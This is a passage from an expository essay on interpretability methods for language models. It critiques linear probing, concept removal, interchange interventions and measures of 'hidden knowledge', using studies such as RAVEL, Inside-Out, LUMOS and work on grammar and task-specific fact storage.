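An earlier example shows why one round may not be enough. Let h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n, where y is the attribute and n is unrelated variation with the same variance. The best probe computes h₁ − h₂. Removing that direction leaves both components equal to n + y/2, so a second probe can still predict y with an R² of 0.2. A second round removes y completely, but it also removes n. If the model needed n for something else, its accuracy would fall even if it didn't use y.

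Lasri and colleagues have some evidence that their method didn't do this kind of damage. Removing verb-learned directions from nouns had no harmful effect, and removing noun-learned directions had little effect on the missing verb. This also suggests that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs.

The linear V-information about a noun's number was close to its maximum in every layer, but removing number from the noun hurt BERT's accuracy only up to layer 8. At the missing verb, V-information started at zero and rose to nearly its maximum in the middle layers, and removing number hurt accuracy only after layer 9. The noun's number had evidently reached the rest of the sentence by about layer 8. After that, a probe could still read it at the noun, but BERT's accuracy on this task no longer depended on it there.

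Much of the information reached the missing verb indirectly, through other tokens. Blocking attention from the missing verb to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10%, while blocking attention from every token to the noun lowered it by up to 40%.

Similarly, attention might copy Nairobi's region to later words by layer 15 of a 28-layer model, while a probe could still read the region at the city's name until layer 28. An experimenter who picks the layer with the best probe score could then be studying information at the name that the model no longer uses.

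### Attributes that a linear probe misses

Lasri and colleagues argue that a model can use an attribute only if a probe can extract it, citing the data-processing inequality. That inequality concerns mutual information, so it doesn't rule out a model using an attribute in a form with no linear V-information.

Saurez and colleagues trained a network to do division, with an MLP as its output step. The network was far more accurate than a linear probe on the same hidden states. The output step's only input was those hidden states, so the network must have used information in them that the linear probe couldn't read.

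A probe can also miss a fact because it is applied at the wrong position in the text. The models trained on one invented biography per person retrieved the employer only after the sentences that preceded it in the biography, so a probe at the person's name did not detect it.

Linear removal wouldn't detect either kind of use. If an attribute is the XOR of two features, the first linear probe finds nothing, so the procedure stops before removing anything. An unchanged output then shows only that the model doesn't depend on a linear encoding at that position.

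### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

A more specific test replaces an attribute instead of deleting it. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, changes one attribute of an entity inside the model, such as a city's country, and checks whether the model's answers about the other attributes stay the same.

This kind of test can help with the problem of country and currency, which most of the measures so far could not solve. Suppose a probe predicts currency well from the hidden states of city names. The experimenter runs the model on Lyon and on Dakar, and copies the part of Dakar's hidden state that the probe reads into Lyon's. She then lets the model continue and asks it about Lyon:

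| What the copied part contains | Currency of Lyon | Country of Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| The currency, stored separately | West African CFA franc | France |
| The country, from which later layers work out the currency | West African CFA franc | Senegal |
| Something that only the probe uses | Euro | France |

In the second case, the probe and the model each learned a map from country to currency. The currency question alone couldn't distinguish the first two cases, so the test has to check other attributes. Real results will be less clear, since a copied part may carry some information about the country, or may disrupt the model so much that it gives neither answer.

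### Interventions that prove too little

To make such a swap, the experimenter has to know which part of the hidden state to copy. A common method is to train an invertible map φ that rearranges the hidden state so that one block of numbers holds the attribute. The experimenter applies φ to two hidden states, swaps the block between them, and applies the inverse of φ before the model continues. The score is the share of swaps after which the model's output matches that of a hypothesised algorithm.

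Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if φ can be any invertible function. Under fairly weak assumptions, some φ gives a perfect score for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. One assumption is that different inputs have different hidden states. A flexible enough φ can then identify the input, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs and put it in the chosen block. After the swap, its inverse can map the result to a hidden state that makes the network produce the required output, which the proof assumes exists for every output. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the network computes the variable, because φ may compute it instead. Mutual information has the same problem, which is why it was 2 bits for every network.

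The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find one from limited data or that it works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues nevertheless found maps that did well on held-out examples. Their task used sentences that introduce two people, say Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's only internal variable was the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% on Pythia language models whose weights were still random.

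They repeated the test throughout the training of the largest of these models, which has 410 million parameters. The model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage. The scores of linear maps roughly tracked the model's ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only when it was fully trained. A linear map is therefore much more informative here, but it misses nonlinear encodings.

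Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to have both. They trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning both pairs match or neither does. In its third layer, linear maps did much worse at controlling whether each pair matched, while nonlinear maps still scored nearly 100%. The nonlinear score would be the same whether the network had switched to a nonlinear encoding by then or had already combined the two comparisons into its answer, in which case the nonlinear map had to reconstruct them.

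By Cover's theorem, even a linear map can fit almost any labels for a few hundred cities. An experimenter studying facts should therefore test her swaps on cities she didn't use to fit the map, and repeat the procedure on an untrained model.

### Hidden knowledge

The third reader is the user. *Inside-Out* asks whether models hold more facts than they express, and begins by defining knowledge so that one can measure both on the same scale. Take a question q, a set of correct answers (including different wordings) and a set of plausible wrong ones. Let S(q, a) be any score for answer a that comes from the model. Knowledge of the fact, for that question, is

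K = (number of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (number of such pairs)

and the full definition averages K over all ways of asking the question. A model has perfect knowledge of a fact, by a given score, if K = 1. It has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score that uses its internal states gives a higher average K than every score that uses only its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

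The study tested three output scores. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, and the second corrects that probability for length. The third is the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when shown it with the question. The internal score comes from a linear probe trained to separate correct answers from wrong ones, using the model's hidden states for the question followed by the answer.

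Each of three models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all tuned to follow instructions) got about 1,700 questions. The questions were about who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Each model answered each of its questions 1,000 times with random sampling, and the researchers added the official answer if it hadn't come up. Another language model graded the answers.

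One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. For Gemma, the scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
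| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe has perfect knowledge by this definition, even though it gave "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct, a cross-entropy of 3.6 bits. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a K of 1 and still be a poor predictor by the information-theoretic measures.

The probe's average K was higher than that of every output score for all three models and all four relations, with an average relative gap of 40%. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama was good at judging proposed answers. In every case, having the model judge a proposed answer did better than either measure of its probability of writing that answer, so a user who asks "Is it Volvo Buses?" can draw on more of the model's knowledge than one who asks for the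 manufacturer.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. When the researchers added the official answer to these lists, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. Luck explains little of this for questions such as those about spouses, where a model gave over 200 different answers on average.

The practical gain was modest. The model's single most direct answer was right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the official answer to the samples would have raised it to 32.0%, but a user can't do that without already knowing the answer.

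### Judging an answer and decoding a value

A probe that decodes an attribute takes the model's hidden state for Nairobi and must output "Africa". The probe in *Inside-Out* takes a hidden state computed after the model has read a proposed answer, and outputs only "correct" or "wrong". With four regions, one could use this second kind of probe to decode the answer by testing all four. For spouses there is no short list of candidates to test, and an ordinary classifier would fail because most correct answers in the test set never occur in training.

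The model also has more information when it judges a proposed answer than when it reads only the question. It can compare the two names through attention, and reading the answer may bring up facts that reading the question didn't. If a model can recall a novelist from his wife's name, but not the wife from the novelist's name, it may recognise the match only because the proposed answer contains her name. A high K is then evidence that the model can recognise the fact, but it doesn't show that the wife's identity was readable at the novelist's name.

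*Inside-Out* points out another weakness of judging single answers. A probe may call an answer wrong because it detects that the model is unsure, without having any information about the right answer. Comparing answers to the same question avoids much of this problem, since the model's general uncertainty about the question affects them all. For the same reason, the researchers trained the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly. A probe trained on all the model's answers could learn which questions the model knows instead of which answers are right.

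But this choice allows another shortcut. The researchers used the model's most direct answers as correct training examples, keeping only those that matched the official wording exactly. They sampled the wrong ones at a high temperature, which makes unusual answers more likely. A probe could partly separate the two by learning what a tidy, typical answer looks like. The official answers that the researchers later added to the lists also have the official wording, so they fit that pattern. This shortcut could inflate the result, but it can't explain all of it, since many wrong candidates are also ordinary names.

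The probe could also have learned that some record labels or manufacturers are the correct answer more often than others. The researchers kept test questions out of the training set, but different questions can still share an answer. They report no control with random labels. A more useful control would add to each question's candidate answers the correct answer to a different question about the same relation. If the probe often ranked that answer first, it would be scoring answers by their form or popularity.

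### Reworded statements and rare entities

The definition of K averages over all ways of asking a question, but *Inside-Out* used a single wording to save computation. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of changing the wording by adding typos to statements, negating them, rearranging them in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes to separate true statements from false ones in each version. Because the training and test statements had the same changes, a drop in performance can't come from a probe failing to transfer to a new style.

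Probes on Llama 3.1 8B initially had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true-or-false statements. Performance fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, which Haller and colleagues measured by the probability the model assigned to them. The linear and nonlinear probes declined at similar rates, while performance declined faster when the model was asked directly. The pattern held across all four model families and four datasets, and for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

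Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to surface form. The model may instead still store the fact but fail to identify what the statement is about. "Niarobi" may not activate what the model has stored about Nairobi, and a bad automatic translation may change the meaning. The sizes of the declines are also hard to compare. The reported slope for one dataset is −1.76, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't be below −1.

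A probe at the last token of an entity's name avoids part of this problem, because rewording the text after the name doesn't change the hidden state at that token. A typo in the name still could.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, looked at how knowledge depends on the training data. They used OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public, and wrote multiple-choice questions about entities that occur very often in it and entities that occur exactly once. A linear probe measured how well the hidden states separate correct from incorrect. Without example questions in the prompt, the scores were:

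| Model size | Accuracy, frequent entities | Accuracy, entities seen once | Probe, frequent entities | Probe, entities seen once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 86.5% | 53.6% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% | 82.8% | 82.2% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% | 72.3% | 84.3% |

The main comparison is 84% against 54% for rare entities in the smallest model. Ye and colleagues interpret this gap as facts that the model encodes but fails to retrieve. They warn that the two metrics aren't directly comparable, and rely on how the conditions rank on each metric. Guessing gives 25% on a four-option question and 50% on a balanced choice between correct and incorrect, so part of the 30-point gap comes from the different scales.

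For frequent entities, the largest model answered best but had the lowest probe score, which is also odd for a measure of stored facts. A probe that separates correct from incorrect answers can succeed by detecting the model's uncertainty, and a model that is nearly always right may have less uncertainty to detect. The 84% therefore suggests that the hidden states contain some information about correctness that the answers don't reflect, but not necessarily the missing fact.

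Asking the models to check their own answers gave different results again. On academic facts from the training data, the smallest model judged its own answers correctly only 28% of the time, and the largest 84%. On events after the training data ended, the largest model was right 55% of the time or less, which is close to guessing.

### Whether probe scores predict behaviour

If probes measured what models can use, models with better probe scores should also perform better. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this for grammar in 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover the grammatical links between words in a sentence. They then compared the probes' accuracy with how often each model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, using a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000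 pairs.

Over the whole benchmark, none of the probes predicted the models' accuracy. The most common type of probe had an adjusted R² of 0.049 (p = 0.117), and a probe that identifies the word each word depends on had a slope of zero. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "himself" with the person they refer to, had a significant relation with any probe.

Agarwal and colleagues are cautious even about that correlation. They also trained a control probe to predict distances between fixed word vectors, which is unrelated to sentence structure. This probe's performance also correlated strongly with the models' performance on one grammatical task, the use of irregular word forms. Models with better hidden states may simply do better on every task, and probes trained on those states may do better too.

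For some of the hardest pairs, they also checked sentence by sentence whether the probe had found the one link that matters, such as the link between a subject and its verb. The probe's success matched the model's only 40% to 60% of the time, depending on the model.

The comparison between models can't rule out a moderate relation. With 32 models, an adjusted R² of 0.049 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant. The sentence-level result is stronger evidence because it compares a probe and a model on the same item.

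Facts may differ from grammar here. In the experiments on invented biographies, training on varied wording improved both the accuracy of probes at a person's name and the models' answers. But those experiments compared ways of training one kind of model. Nobody has shown that probe scores for facts predict which of 32 different models will answer best.

### One fact, several tasks

A single probe score also can't predict behaviour if a model's success depends on the form of the question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) studies whether different tasks draw on the same stored fact. It tests each of 230 facts, such as the capital of France, with sentence completion, gap filling, an open question, two kinds of multiple choice and a true-or-false statement. The tests were run on 105 checkpoints from OLMo-3-7B's training.

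If all tasks share one store, a fact the model can already retrieve for one task should become available for a second task as soon as the model is competent at the second task. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, the fact did not become available.

The standard for competence weakens this result. Elhelo and colleagues counted a model as competent at a task once it could reliably retrieve 25% of the facts. At that point, the model may still fail on the other 75% because it is only beginning to learn the task, even if all the tasks draw on a shared store of facts. In a statistical test, particular combinations of fact and task explained 23% of the variance in the final model's scores. This could also happen without separate stores, because very familiar facts may score near the maximum on every task, so that the choice of task can affect only the less familiar ones.

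Their experiments on the model's components are more direct. They searched three models for a small set of neurons and attention heads tied to a single fact on a single task. Switching the set off had to eliminate that answer but leave answers about the same fact on other tasks, and about other facts on the same task, largely unchanged. Copying the set's activity into a prompt with the entity's name removed had to restore the answer. They consistently found such sets, but the sets for multiple choice and similar tasks overlapped more with other sets than did the sets for tasks where the model writes the answer.

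These sets needn't contain separate copies of the fact. A model could store France's capital once and use different components to carry it into an open answer and a multiple-choice answer. Damaging the components used for only one of these tasks would then affect only that task.

A probe at the name can't distinguish these possibilities. When the question follows the name, the hidden state of "France" is the same for every task, and so is any probe score based on it. The differences between tasks arise at later tokens, where the model processes the question and retrieves the relevant information.
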